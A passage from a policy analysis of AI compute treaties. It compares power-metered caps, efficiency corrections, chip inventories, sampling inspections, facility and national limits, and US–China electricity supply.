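Faster readings reveal more than whether a site is training, because the rhythm depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each step and how the work is divided among chips. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered the structure and even the parameters of neural networks from physical signals of this kind, mostly measured close to the chip. Operators would have reason to object if a rival's inspectors kept such recordings. The meter could analyze the signal inside its sealed case and report only the energy used and whether it had detected the rhythm, but both governments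 would then have to trust the software as well as the seal.

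## Whether correcting for efficiency requires counting the chips

An efficiency-adjusted cap would make up for the difference between Huawei's and Nvidia's hardware by setting each state's power limit according to the performance per watt of its chips. But a power meter would not show which chips a state was using, even if it could recognize training. Inspectors might have to count the chips to find the right adjustment, and they might then not need to measure power.

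### Four ways to adjust a cap

A state's rated compute is the sum, over every type of chip it runs, of the power that type uses (P) and its rated compute per megawatt (e):

**compute = P<sub>1</sub> × e<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> × e<sub>2</sub> + … = total power × average compute per megawatt**

Meters measure total power, and the four corrections below differ in their source for the chips' average efficiency. The table is for a treaty meant to limit each state to one million H100-equivalents, which need 797 MW of IT load on Nvidia's GB200 racks.

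| Correction | Rule | What the parties have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | The United States gets 797 MW and China gets 2.3 times as much, for as long as the treaty lasts | The efficiency gap on the day of signing |
| Declared average | Each state declares its fleet's average compute per megawatt, and its cap is one million divided by that figure | The true average of each fleet, at all times |
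| Ratings by chip type | Inspectors multiply the metered power of each chip type by that type's rating, and the sum may not exceed one million | Which chips are behind each meter |
| Best-chip presumption | Inspectors multiply all of a state's power by the rating of the most efficient chip it could have | The best chip within each state's reach |

### What a state gains by changing its chips

Suppose a treaty gives China 200 MW of IT load on the understanding that its data centers run Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, which would have a combined rated speed of about 107 EFLOP/s. The United States gets 86 MW, which is what GB200 racks need for the same speed. If China fills its 200 MW with GB200 racks instead, it has about 248 EFLOP/s, 2.3 times as much as the United States, and power meters would not reveal the change because the load would still be 200 MW.

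Any binding power cap gives a state a reason to install more efficient chips, and the higher the cap, the more compute the state gains by doing so. By replacing CloudMatrix systems with GB200s, China would gain 61 EFLOP/s under an equal cap of 86 MW and 141 EFLOP/s under the adjusted cap of 200 MW.

The swap would take about 99,000 Nvidia accelerators. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought 312,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025, which is about 125,000 chips if all of them were B200s, the type in a GB200 rack. China may therefore already have enough, although ordinary servers are probably easier to smuggle than complete racks.

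The swap would be legal under a fixed ratio, because the treaty limits only megawatts. Under a declared average, honest reporting of the new chips would cut China's cap from 200 MW to about 86 MW. Under ratings by chip type, the 200 MW would count as 248 EFLOP/s against an allowance of 107. Running all 200 MW on GB200s would break the treaty under either correction, so China could gain from the swap only by hiding it. The best-chip presumption removes even that gain, provided it already counts every Chinese megawatt as powering GB200s.

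### The collapse argument

The case against efficiency-adjusted caps has four premises:

1. To correct a power reading for efficiency, the parties have to know the mix of chips behind it.
2. They cannot learn the mix from the power reading.
3. They can verify the mix only with a chip inventory, a checked record of how many accelerators of each type a state has and where they are.
4. An inventory already gives the state's compute, so the power reading adds nothing.

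If all four are true, an efficiency-adjusted power cap is really a limit on chips, and the power meters are unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart make a similar point about treaties that track data centers. Inspectors who enter a data center will end up checking whether it holds AI chips and what the chips are doing, so monitoring the chips from the start might be easier.

The argument is strongest against ratings by chip type, because there the power cancels out. A chip's rating is its speed divided by its power, r/p. N identical chips running at full load use N × p of power. Multiplying that by the rating gives N × p × r/p = N × r, the number of chips times the speed of each. For example, 100 MW of CloudMatrix systems at 0.54 EFLOP/s per megawatt comes to 54 EFLOP/s. Counting 179 systems at 0.3 EFLOP/s each also gives about 54 EFLOP/s, without measuring power.

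### Corrections that ignore the mix

The first premise is false for a fixed ratio. Negotiators can agree on 2.3, or any other number, from published specifications and bargaining, and nobody has to inspect a data center afterward. But the ratio goes out of date as chips improve and as trade changes the mix of chips in use. If China bought three million of Nvidia's H200s, as in McGuire's scenario, its average efficiency would rise by about a third, from 440 to 580 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while its allowance stayed the same. The mix could also shift toward domestic chips. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will capture about half of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026.

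The best-chip presumption also doesn't require inspectors to know the mix of chips, but it penalizes the state with the weaker chips. A Chinese site with 100 MW of CloudMatrix systems has about 54,000 H100-equivalents, yet inspectors would count 125,500 if they presumed GB200s. If the treaty presumes the same best chip for both states, both get the same number of megawatts, and the difference in efficiency goes uncorrected. The presumption helps China only if the United States accepts that the best chip China could have is worse than the best American chip, which is hard to argue while smuggled B200s are in Chinese data centers. Each new generation of Nvidia chips would restart the dispute over what China could obtain.

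The presumption would be fairer if a state could rebut it one site at a time. A Chinese operator that opened its 100 MW site and proved that it held CloudMatrix systems would free about 71,000 H100-equivalents of allowance for use elsewhere. A state could still keep its most secret sites closed, but every watt there would be counted as if it fed a GB200. This is probably the best option that avoids a national inventory, because it rewards disclosure instead of concealment, though someone would still have to check the chips at the sites that open.

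### Whether a power reading can identify a chip

The second premise is well supported at the level of a whole site. For instance, Epoch AI cut its compute estimate for Huawei's Wuhu campus by almost half, but its power estimate for the campus barely changed.

Epoch AI usually infers a site's chips from estimates of what its owner has bought, assuming that chips enter service about three months after sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses B200s. The method works less well in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts all Chinese buyers into one category, so it doesn't show each company's mix of chips. Even the national totals are indirect, since Epoch AI bases its figures for Huawei's sales on other analysts' estimates.

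A meter on each rack would reveal more. A CloudMatrix system spreads 559 kW over 16 racks, or about 35 kW per rack, while a GB200 rack uses 145 kW. An inspector who saw racks drawing four times the expected power would know something was wrong. But a rack's power depends on how densely its chips are packed, and an operator could bring it down to the expected level by putting the same Nvidia chips into ordinary eight-chip servers, a few to a rack.

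Very fast measurements at the chip might reveal more. *HAWC-Leak* (2026) describes a classifier that used power consumption to tell apart workloads on different accelerator designs with 100% accuracy. The test ran one workload at a time on a laboratory circuit board, in conditions very different from those in a hall of commercial accelerators. Gargiulo and Kulp recognized training from the current of one H200, but they have not yet shown that their method works on other hardware.

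*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a related check, also on one H200, that compares the chip's supply current with recordings of the declared work. The check is reliable only if those recordings are, so to identify chips this way, inspectors would need trusted recordings of every Nvidia and Huawei chip model running many kinds of work. They would also have to attach a probe to the chip's power cable, and inspectors with that much access could open the server and identify the chip by sight.

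Knowing a chip's type would not show how much computation it did, either. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI chip's utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%, and that there is no simple way to deduce its rate of computation from measurements. This would be a problem for a treaty that limited total operations, but not for one that limited rated compute.

Mixed hardware makes the problem worse. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and a second can do either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator gives each server the job it does best, for a total of 400 operations, but declares that each did the other job, for a total of 200. If the measurements fit both accounts, half of the work stays hidden. Baker and colleagues would counter this by accepting only declarations that use the machines nearly as efficiently as possible.

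### Checking a declared mix by sampling

The third premise is too strong. Inspectors can check a declared mix without examining every chip, by inspecting a random sample of racks. If a share p of the racks don't match the state's declaration, the probability that n random checks find at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With 10% of racks misdeclared, 29 checks would find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.9<sup>29</sup>, or about 95%.

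The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet. A 200 MW site full of CloudMatrix systems has about 4,300 racks with accelerators, so 29 checks cover less than 1% of them. If 10% of all the racks in the country were misdeclared, 29 checks would also be enough for the whole country.

The table shows how many checks it takes to catch smaller deceptions. The last column gives the extra compute the operator would gain by replacing CloudMatrix systems with GB200s that use the same share of the site's power.

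| Share misdeclared | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 39% |
| 10% | 29 | 13% |
| 5% | 59 | 7% |
| 1% | 299 | 1.3% |

Picking racks at random can easily miss GB200s, because a GB200 rack uses so much more power than a CloudMatrix rack. A state that wanted to run 10% of a site's power through GB200s would need only about 2.6% of the racks, and 29 checks would find one only about half the time. Inspectors can correct for this by picking metered circuits at random, with each circuit's chance proportional to the power it carries, and opening the equipment it feeds. Auditors use the same method when they sample a company's accounts by the dollar, so that a large invoice is more likely to be picked than a small one.

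Sampling by power can also estimate the average efficiency, even if the state has declared no list of chips. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of a country's power feeds Ascend 910Cs, 30% feeds Nvidia H20s and 10% feeds GB200s. The true average is 516 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A hundred random checks would usually come within about 11% of it, and four hundred within 6%. That is more accurate than a satellite estimate of a single site's power.

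But sampling works only if inspectors can open any circuit they select before anyone can swap the hardware. They also need a way to identify the chip, since a label is weak evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing its performance with that of known reference chips, or taking one apart and scanning its layers. Huawei sells one chip in several grades, which makes identification harder.

It is also much easier to prove that some racks are misdeclared than to prove how many. If 3 of 29 racks fail, the best guess is that 10% are misdeclared, but the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. A treaty should therefore specify what follows from a single failure, such as a larger sample at the state's expense. Sampling at declared sites will not find chips kept at undeclared sites.

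The collapse argument therefore applies fully to ratings by chip type, because inspectors have to know which chips are behind every meter, and a record of that is an inventory even if they verify it by sampling. Strictly speaking, the argument doesn't apply to a declared average, which needs only the random sample. But a government that lets foreign inspectors open any rack in the country has already accepted most of what makes an inventory hard to agree to. The argument doesn't apply to fixed ratios or the best-chip presumption, because neither requires knowing the mix of chips.

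### China's mixed fleet

Every correction is hard to apply to China, because its data centers hold Huawei chips, weaker Chinese designs, Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market and smuggled Nvidia chips. The table gives ChinaTalk's estimates for the end of 2025, with each group's approximate yield per megawatt of IT load.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
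| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 430 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 320 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 1,165 |

Analysts know least about the most efficient chips. The high estimate of smuggled compute is seven times the low one.

Analysts disagree on whose chips provide most of China's compute. Epoch AI's page on chip owners reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source within the past year, measured by rated speed, but its count excludes smuggled chips. Without those chips, ChinaTalk's figures are about 700,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 440,000 for Nvidia, but including them puts Nvidia ahead.

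Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* cites estimates from the market research firm IDC that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards to China in 2025 and Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million. IDC's Nvidia count for that one year exceeds the 1.9 million legal Nvidia chips that ChinaTalk counts across all years. IDC probably includes smaller cards that ChinaTalk leaves out.

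Knowing the chips' manufacturer would not be enough to correct for efficiency. Nvidia's GB200 yields almost six times as much compute per megawatt as its H20, a much wider gap than the one between the GB200 and Huawei's CloudMatrix.

There is also no single correct ratio for a mixed fleet. A state under a binding cap switches off its least efficient chips first, so the average efficiency of the chips still running depends on how low the cap is. The next table assumes that the United States uses only GB200s and that China, whose fleet includes Huawei's 2026 production, runs its most efficient chips first.

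| Compute limit for each state (H100-equivalents) | American power | Chinese power | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 398 MW | 470 MW | 1.2 |
| 1 million | 797 MW | 1,380 MW | 1.7 |
| 2 million | 1,594 MW | 3,670 MW | 2.3 |

The usual ratio of 2.3 is right for the two-million limit only by coincidence. At a limit of 500,000, China could get nine-tenths of its compute from smuggled chips alone and would need hardly any extra power. The correct ratio depends as much on the amount of smuggled compute, which is uncertain, as on the limit. For the one-million limit, it is 1.1 at the top of ChinaTalk's range for smuggled compute and 2.1 at the bottom.

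Applied to this fleet, the four corrections give very different results, even if China reports everything truthfully. The limit is again one million H100-equivalents.

| Correction | China's cap | Compute China could run (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio of 2.3 | 1,840 MW | 1.2 million |
| Declared average of 440 per MW | 2,270 MW | 1.4 million |
| Ratings by chip type | 1,380 MW | 1.0 million |
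| Best-chip presumption (GB200) | 797 MW | 0.7 million |

The declared average does worst. The figure of 440 covers all the chips China owns, but under a 2,270 MW cap China would leave its H20s and weakest domestic chips off, and the rest average about 630. The treaty would have to use the average of the running chips, which changes whenever an operator switches a hall on or off. The average also has to weight each chip type by its power. Counting every chip equally lowers China's figure from 440 to 400 and would give it 10% more megawatts.

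Only ratings by chip type reach the intended million, and they depend on a complete and honest declaration. China would find this awkward because it would have to list chips whose import broke American law and name the companies that hold them. The Chinese government may not know the full list itself. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips worldwide to a named company, and that it attributes 1.12 million of these to China. To get a truthful inventory, a treaty would probably have to guarantee that nobody would be punished for chips declared by a certain date.

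Inspectors could manage without a full inventory if they concentrated on the efficient chips. If they knew nothing about the mix, 2 GW of Chinese IT load could mean anything from 430,000 H100-equivalents (all H20s) to 2.5 million (all GB200s). If they had only ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips, and Ascend 910Cs used the rest of the power, the most China could run on 2 GW would be between 1.2 and 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Counting a few hundred thousand Nvidia chips would narrow the range more than counting millions of Ascends and H20s.

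### What power adds to an inventory

The fourth premise holds for a treaty that limits only how much compute a state may own. The draft by Scher and colleagues would locate existing chips, bring them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. With those records, a treaty could limit rated compute without measuring power or settling disputes about clock speeds, cooling and conversion factors. But the premise assumes that the inventory is complete and that it doesn't matter whether the chips are running. Power readings help check for chips missing from the inventory and show whether the listed ones are running.

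Suppose a site declares 179 CloudMatrix systems, which use at most 100 MW. If the meter on its IT load reads 130 MW, the site has undeclared equipment drawing at least 30 MW. That could be 54 more CloudMatrix systems totaling 16 EFLOP/s, or 207 GB200 racks totaling 37 EFLOP/s. Inspectors can't tell which from the meter, but the reading gives them good reason to search the building.

A careful operator could hide chips without the meter ever passing the site's declared power. Declared chips seldom all run at full power, so a site that declares 100 MW of equipment might average 70 MW, which leaves room for 30 MW of hidden GB200s. Those would add compute equal to more than two-thirds of what the site declared.

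Closing that gap requires meters on the declared equipment as well as on the whole site. Baker and colleagues suggest metering the units that distribute power to each server, as a way to count the hours that chips are active. Inspectors could subtract the sum of those readings from the site's total. Any power left over after subtracting known loads, such as switches and storage, is going to undeclared equipment, no matter how hard the declared chips are working. With meters accurate to 2%, the uncertainty at a 100 MW site is about 2 MW, enough to run GB200s with the computing power of roughly 2,500 H100s.

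An inventory needs both this comparison and random hardware checks. The comparison can reveal extra chips, but not a switch to more efficient ones. If an operator replaces each CloudMatrix system with nearly four GB200 racks, the power stays the same and the readings from the two sets of meters still match. Random checks would catch that substitution, but they would miss an undeclared room, because inspectors sample only the circuits they know about.

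Power draw also shows whether chips are in use, which an inventory cannot. ChinaTalk estimates from the demand side that the work of Chinese developers would need a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.8 million if the whole fleet averaged 20% utilization. An inventory would show which of those fleets exists, and meters would help show its utilization.

The simplest case is a chip that should not be running. The measures that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient for known facilities include switching off hardware whose use nobody can verify and continuously checking that it stays off. A power meter can do most of that checking without an efficiency factor, because the permitted reading is close to zero whichever company made the chips.

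## Limits on each facility compared with a national total

A treaty can apply a limit on chips or megawatts to each facility or to a whole country. A limit on each facility targets large training runs, which need many chips working closely together. A national total restricts everything a country does with AI, including serving customers and running many small experiments.

Each kind of limit allows something that the other forbids. If the only rule were a cap of 100 MW of IT load per site, a state with 30 GW of chips could still run all of them by spreading them across 300 sites. If the only rule were a national total of 2 GW, a state could put all 2 GW at one site and use it for a single training run.

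A facility threshold can set a maximum size, or it can set the size above which an operator must register the site and admit inspectors. Existing proposals include both kinds.

### Converting the proposed thresholds into megawatts

Two of the drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compared limit computing speed in FLOP/s. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, sets thresholds a tenth as high as Aguirre's. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

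The table converts these thresholds into IT load, using the chips' peak speeds in dense BF16, a 16-bit format. For example, 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s takes about 56 GB200 racks at 145 kW each, or 33 CloudMatrix systems at 559 kW each.

| Threshold | Role | H100-equivalents | IT load on GB200 | IT load on CloudMatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s | Scher and colleagues: most allowed outside monitored facilities | 16 | 0.013 MW | 0.029 MW |
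| 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | Miotti and colleagues: license | 101 | 0.08 MW | 0.19 MW |
| 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | Aguirre: reporting and extra checks | 1,011 | 0.8 MW | 1.9 MW |
| 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s | Miotti and colleagues: prohibited | 10,111 | 8 MW | 19 MW |
| 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | Aguirre: prohibited | 101,112 | 81 MW | 186 MW |

*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips with a combined speed of 7.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. That is a little below the speed Miotti and colleagues would prohibit, and GB200 racks could match it with 6 MW. At 40% utilization, a site capable of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s would need about eight years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the limit on a training run in both Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals. A site capable of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s would need about nine and a half months.

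The megawatt figures cover only the systems. Epoch AI adds 14% to server power for other IT equipment, which would raise 8 MW to about 9 MW and 19 MW to about 21 MW. The number format matters much more. In 8-bit arithmetic, GB200 racks need only 4 MW to reach 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, while Huawei's systems still need 19 MW because their chips don't support FP8.

A treaty could also specify a number format poorly suited to AI work. One draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. An H100 does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed, so a limit of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s under that definition would allow about 150,000 H100s instead of 10,000. Even with a shared format, operation counts may not be comparable across chips. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that an operation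 no longer represents the same amount of work on every design, and gives the example of a FuriosaAI chip whose basic operation does more computation per unit of data than a GPU's.

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre applies his upper limit to the rate of computing behind a model's outputs, not strictly to a facility. An appendix, *Compute accounting technical details*, treats that rate as roughly the speed of the cluster running the model. A large data center could therefore contain several clusters that are each below 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s and still comply, but a meter on the building would record only their sum. His lower threshold fits a facility rule better, because he would require extra verification for chips in any "high-speed-interconnected cluster" capable of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.

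### The same megawatts on different chips

A threshold set in megawatts corresponds to different amounts of compute on different hardware. If the threshold were 10 MW of IT load, a CloudMatrix site would come under the rule with about 5,400 H100-equivalents, 43% of what a GB200 site could have at the same power.

Huawei's campus at Horinger would comply with Aguirre's upper limit of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, since Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. But if negotiators converted that limit to power based on GB200s, the treaty would allow only 81 MW, and Horinger uses 170 MW. If they set the limit at 186 MW to suit Huawei's hardware, an American site could use that power to run GB200s and reach 2.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s.

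The gap can be wider within one company's products. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering compute, reports that AMD's MI308X has the same memory and power rating as its MI300X but only 17.8% of the computing speed. The largest American sites also differ in compute per watt. Epoch AI lists Amazon's New Carlisle campus first in the world by IT power, at 1,037 MW, but third by compute. Colossus 2 in Memphis has 9% less power than New Carlisle and 36% more compute.

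This distortion does less harm in a registration rule than in a prohibition. If a Chinese operator has to register a site with 6,000 H100-equivalents and an American operator with the same capacity does not, the Chinese operator faces extra paperwork and inspection but can keep all its chips running. Under a prohibition, it would have to switch some of them off.

### Where power stops being a usable signal

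Satellites reliably find data centers only above about 10 MW. A GB200 site running at the speed that Miotti and colleagues would prohibit uses 10 to 11 MW including cooling, which is right at that detection threshold. A CloudMatrix site running at the same speed uses 22 to 26 MW and would be much easier to find.

Lower thresholds also cover many more data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers of all kinds above 0.1 MW worldwide, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW. Inspectors could visit all of those above 10 MW within a few years. Aguirre's lower threshold, at 0.8 to 1.9 MW, falls between those two sizes, and Miotti and colleagues' license threshold would cover most of the 10,000 to 30,000.

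A site at the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents uses too little power to be found that way. Six of Nvidia's B200s or twenty of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs provide about that much compute, and they use 13 to 30 kW with their share of the system. By Scher and Thiergart's conversion, that is the consumption of 12 to 27 American homes, so the equipment would fit unnoticed in a small office building. A complete GB200 rack has 11 times the limit, but its 145 kW would not stand out on a supermarket's electricity bill. The draft can set the limit this low only because it tracks the chips.

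Chip progress will push the higher thresholds in the same direction. If performance per watt improves by 40% a year, the power needed to reach 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s on the newest hardware will fall from 8 MW to about 1.5 MW in five years. *Keep the Future Human* acknowledges that faster hardware makes ever smaller clusters subject to a fixed compute limit. Negotiators could keep the threshold fixed in megawatts, which satellites can check, but the compute possible below it would grow about fivefold over the same period. They could instead keep it fixed in FLOP/s, but they would lose the ability to find violations by satellite.

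### Splitting a cluster across sites

An operator can avoid a facility limit by spreading its chips over several buildings. A treaty therefore has to define how far apart two buildings must be to count as separate sites. Epoch AI groups buildings that share an operator or a hardware owner and are usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. That rule works for a database, but under a treaty an operator could avoid it by building 11 km away.

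More efficient chips make it easier to split compute among sites that each stay under a power limit. If the limit were 10 MW per site, an American operator would need nine sites with GB200s to reach 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, and a Chinese operator would need nineteen with CloudMatrix systems.

Whether the separated chips can still train one model depends mainly on the network between them. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data and regularly combines its changes with those from the other sites. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, produces a terabyte of changes. If the sites exchange them every second, about as often as Kimpson and colleagues assumed in their simulation, the connection has to carry 8 terabits a second in each direction, which a pair of modern long-distance optical fibers can do. If the sites exchange changes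 every hundred seconds, 80 gigabits a second is enough, but the copies diverge between exchanges and may learn less from the same computation. Distance itself is a minor problem, since light travels 1,000 km through glass in 5 milliseconds.

Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra in several data centers, and OpenAI reported the same of GPT-4.5 in 2025. Both companies had very fast private networks, so their experience is weak evidence that a secret project could do the same over ordinary connections. The public evidence on training over slow networks comes from smaller models. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents, but the run used only about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, 6% of the MIRI draft's limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list low-bandwidth training among the trends that will make compute thresholds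 harder to enforce.

Cost is unlikely to stop a government that badly wants a forbidden training run from splitting it across many small sites. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility connections. If using many small sites raised the $12 billion by half, the whole project would cost 16% more.

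One remedy is to count linked chips as one facility, wherever they are. Aguirre's phrase "high-speed-interconnected" does this. He also suggests chips that can connect only to others on an approved list, which would directly cap the size of a cluster. Power meters can't show which sites are linked, but fast ones might offer a clue, because if two sites exchange results at every step, their power use should dip at the same moments. Nobody seems to have tested this, and sites that exchanged results only occasionally would be much harder to match.

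### Adding up a national total

Splitting a cluster across sites doesn't change its total power, so a national total removes this loophole as long as inspectors know about all the sites. It also reduces the effect of measurement errors. A satellite estimate for one site is usually within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the errors were independent, the estimated total for twenty 100 MW sites would be within about 8% of the truth in four cases out of five. Errors at sites that share a design would not be independent.

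Missing sites are a bigger source of error. If Epoch AI's database covers 45% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 78%, the true total is about 2.2 times what it contains, with a range of 1.3 to 3.3. An earlier edition, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, located 15% of the world's AI chips, so coverage seems to be improving quickly. But Epoch AI can estimate the missing share only because it separately estimates how many chips manufacturers have sold. The parties to a treaty that counted power alone would have no such figure and could not tell how much they had missed.

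The coverage estimate is also global, so it doesn't show how complete the database is for either state. Most of the listed sites are American. The three Chinese campuses described in earlier sections, at Horinger, Wuhu and Ulanqab, together have about 590 MW of IT power. China's chips would need about ten times that. The rest of the chips are at other sites or not yet installed.

Much of the missing compute may be at sites too small to attract attention. One edition of the database lists 96 sites totaling 15.1 GW of IT power, an average of 157 MW each. Epoch AI warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could together be significant. Two hundred sites of 5 MW each would use half of a 2 GW allowance, and satellites might detect none of them.

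Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, the parties need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins. A treaty that counted only megawatts would not track new chips, so a state could fill new hidden sites with them every year, and inspectors could never stop searching.

Inspectors also have to separate AI from everything else that data centers do, and under a national total, small errors can add up to a large share of the limit. For example, a country's data centers might use 20 GW, of which it declares 2 GW, its full allowance, as AI. If 5% of the other 18 GW feeds accelerators, the country has another 0.9 GW of AI, nearly half its allowance. A limit on each facility is less exposed to this problem because inspectors can concentrate on the largest sites and check them hall by hall.

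### Computing rented abroad

A national total requires a rule for which country's total includes a foreign site. Epoch AI ranks DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, fifth in the world by IT power, at 473 MW. The table shows how three possible rules would treat a hypothetical site in Malaysia where a Chinese developer rents chips owned by an American company.

| Rule | Whose total includes the site | What inspectors need |
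|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia's, or nobody's if Malaysia has not joined | The site's power use |
| Owner of the chips | The United States' | Ownership records |
| User of the chips | China's | Customer contracts and usage logs |

Only the first rule works with power readings alone, but it leaves the largest gap. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad. That much computing would draw roughly 800 MW on GB200s, two-fifths of a 2 GW allowance, and more on older chips. If a treaty covered only power used inside the two countries, both would have a reason to move their computing to a third country.

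Customer contracts would be the hardest evidence to obtain. Epoch AI says it often can't learn who uses a data center, or how much of it they use, because the rental agreements are secret. One customer can also rent through another, and a site can change customers from one week to the next while its power stays the same. Counting by owner is more stable, because chips change owners less often than they change users.

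A facility limit largely avoids the question because it applies to a building wherever it is and whoever rents it, as long as the host country has joined. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join because they expect that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

### Registration combined with a national total

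Combining the two limits would make up for some of their weaknesses. Under one design, every data center above 10 MW would have to register, whether or not it ran AI. Inspectors would determine which halls contained accelerators and meter the power those halls used, and each state's sum could not exceed its national limit. Countries that hosted large sites would have to join the register too.

If all data centers had to be registered, inspectors would not need to determine from outside whether a site was used for AI. They could prove a violation by finding an unregistered 25 MW data center, without measuring its exact power or knowing anything about its chips. The number of sites also looks manageable, although the range of 335 to 1,325 dates from 2023 and is surely too low by now. A limit on the national total would then stop a state from multiplying its registered sites.

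The design would leave sites below 10 MW unregistered. To finish a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization, a state would need 233 MW of GB200s or 539 MW of CloudMatrix systems. Hiding the run would take at least 24 unregistered sites with GB200s or 54 with CloudMatrix systems, all linked and kept secret. That seems difficult enough to be a real obstacle for now. If chips' energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, five sites would be enough in five years for a state with the newest American hardware.

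The parties could allow for small unregistered sites by subtracting a fixed reserve from each national total. With a reserve of 10%, a state with a 2 GW limit could run 1.8 GW at registered sites, and the parties would assume that unregistered sites were using the other 200 MW. The size of the reserve would be a guess, and it would penalize a state that had no hidden sites. But if the treaty reduced the reserve for each small site a state opened to inspection, both sides would have a reason to register these sites voluntarily.

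The combination does not work for stricter training limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but a single site with 2.3 MW of GB200s could reach that limit in 100 days. Reaching the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the same time would take less than a quarter of a megawatt, or two GB200 racks.

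## Electricity supply and what each side could accept

Both governments have to agree on the numbers, whether a limit applies to each facility or to a whole country. They would bargain from opposite positions, because China has far more electricity than the United States but far fewer good chips.

### How much electricity each country has

China used 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the Chinese power industry's annual report, reproduced in Zhitongcaijing's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 1,190 GW, compared with roughly 450 GW in the United States. China also added ten times as much generating capacity as the United States that year, though the American figure, from EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), covers only utility-scale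 plants.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average electricity use | 1,190 GW | 450 GW |
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | 550 GW | 53 GW |
| Additions expected in 2026 | over 400 GW of wind and solar | 86 GW of all types |
| All AI chips at full load, with cooling | 8 GW | 31 GW |
| AI chips' share of average use | 0.7% | 7% |

The last two rows use the earlier estimates of each country's chips at the end of 2026 (6.1 GW and 24 GW of IT load) and assume a PUE of 1.3. They cover only AI chips, which are part of total data center demand.

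The capacity figures exaggerate China's lead. Wind and solar made up 440 GW of its 550 GW, and they run at full power only part of the time. GMT8 Press' *The National Energy Administration releases national electricity statistics for January-March 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese generating equipment ran for the equivalent of 703 hours at full power, out of the quarter's 2,160. Growth in actual output is a better measure. China generated 488 billion kilowatt-hours more in 2025 than in 2024, or 56 GW on average over the year.

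Of the American additions planned for 2026, 51% are solar, 14% wind and 28% batteries, which generate nothing. If the solar plants average 25% of their capacity, the wind farms 35% and everything else 60%, the new plants will supply about 19 GW. China's lead in new supply is therefore closer to three to one than ten to one. But its AI chips use only a quarter as much power as America's, so each gigawatt goes much further.

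China has less spare power at peak demand than these totals suggest. The only mandatory target among the sixteen in China's official power-system plan for 2026–2030 is to raise "supply adequacy" from below 1.1 in 2025 to above 1.1 by 2030. The plan does not define the term. If it means dependable supply divided by peak demand, 1.1 would be a margin of about 150 GW over the record summer peak of 1,508 GW, and China had less than that in 2025.

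### Whether China is short of chips or of power

The best-known version of this claim comes from Patel and colleagues, who wrote in April 2025 that China is short of chips but not of power. They wrote that since 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire American grid.

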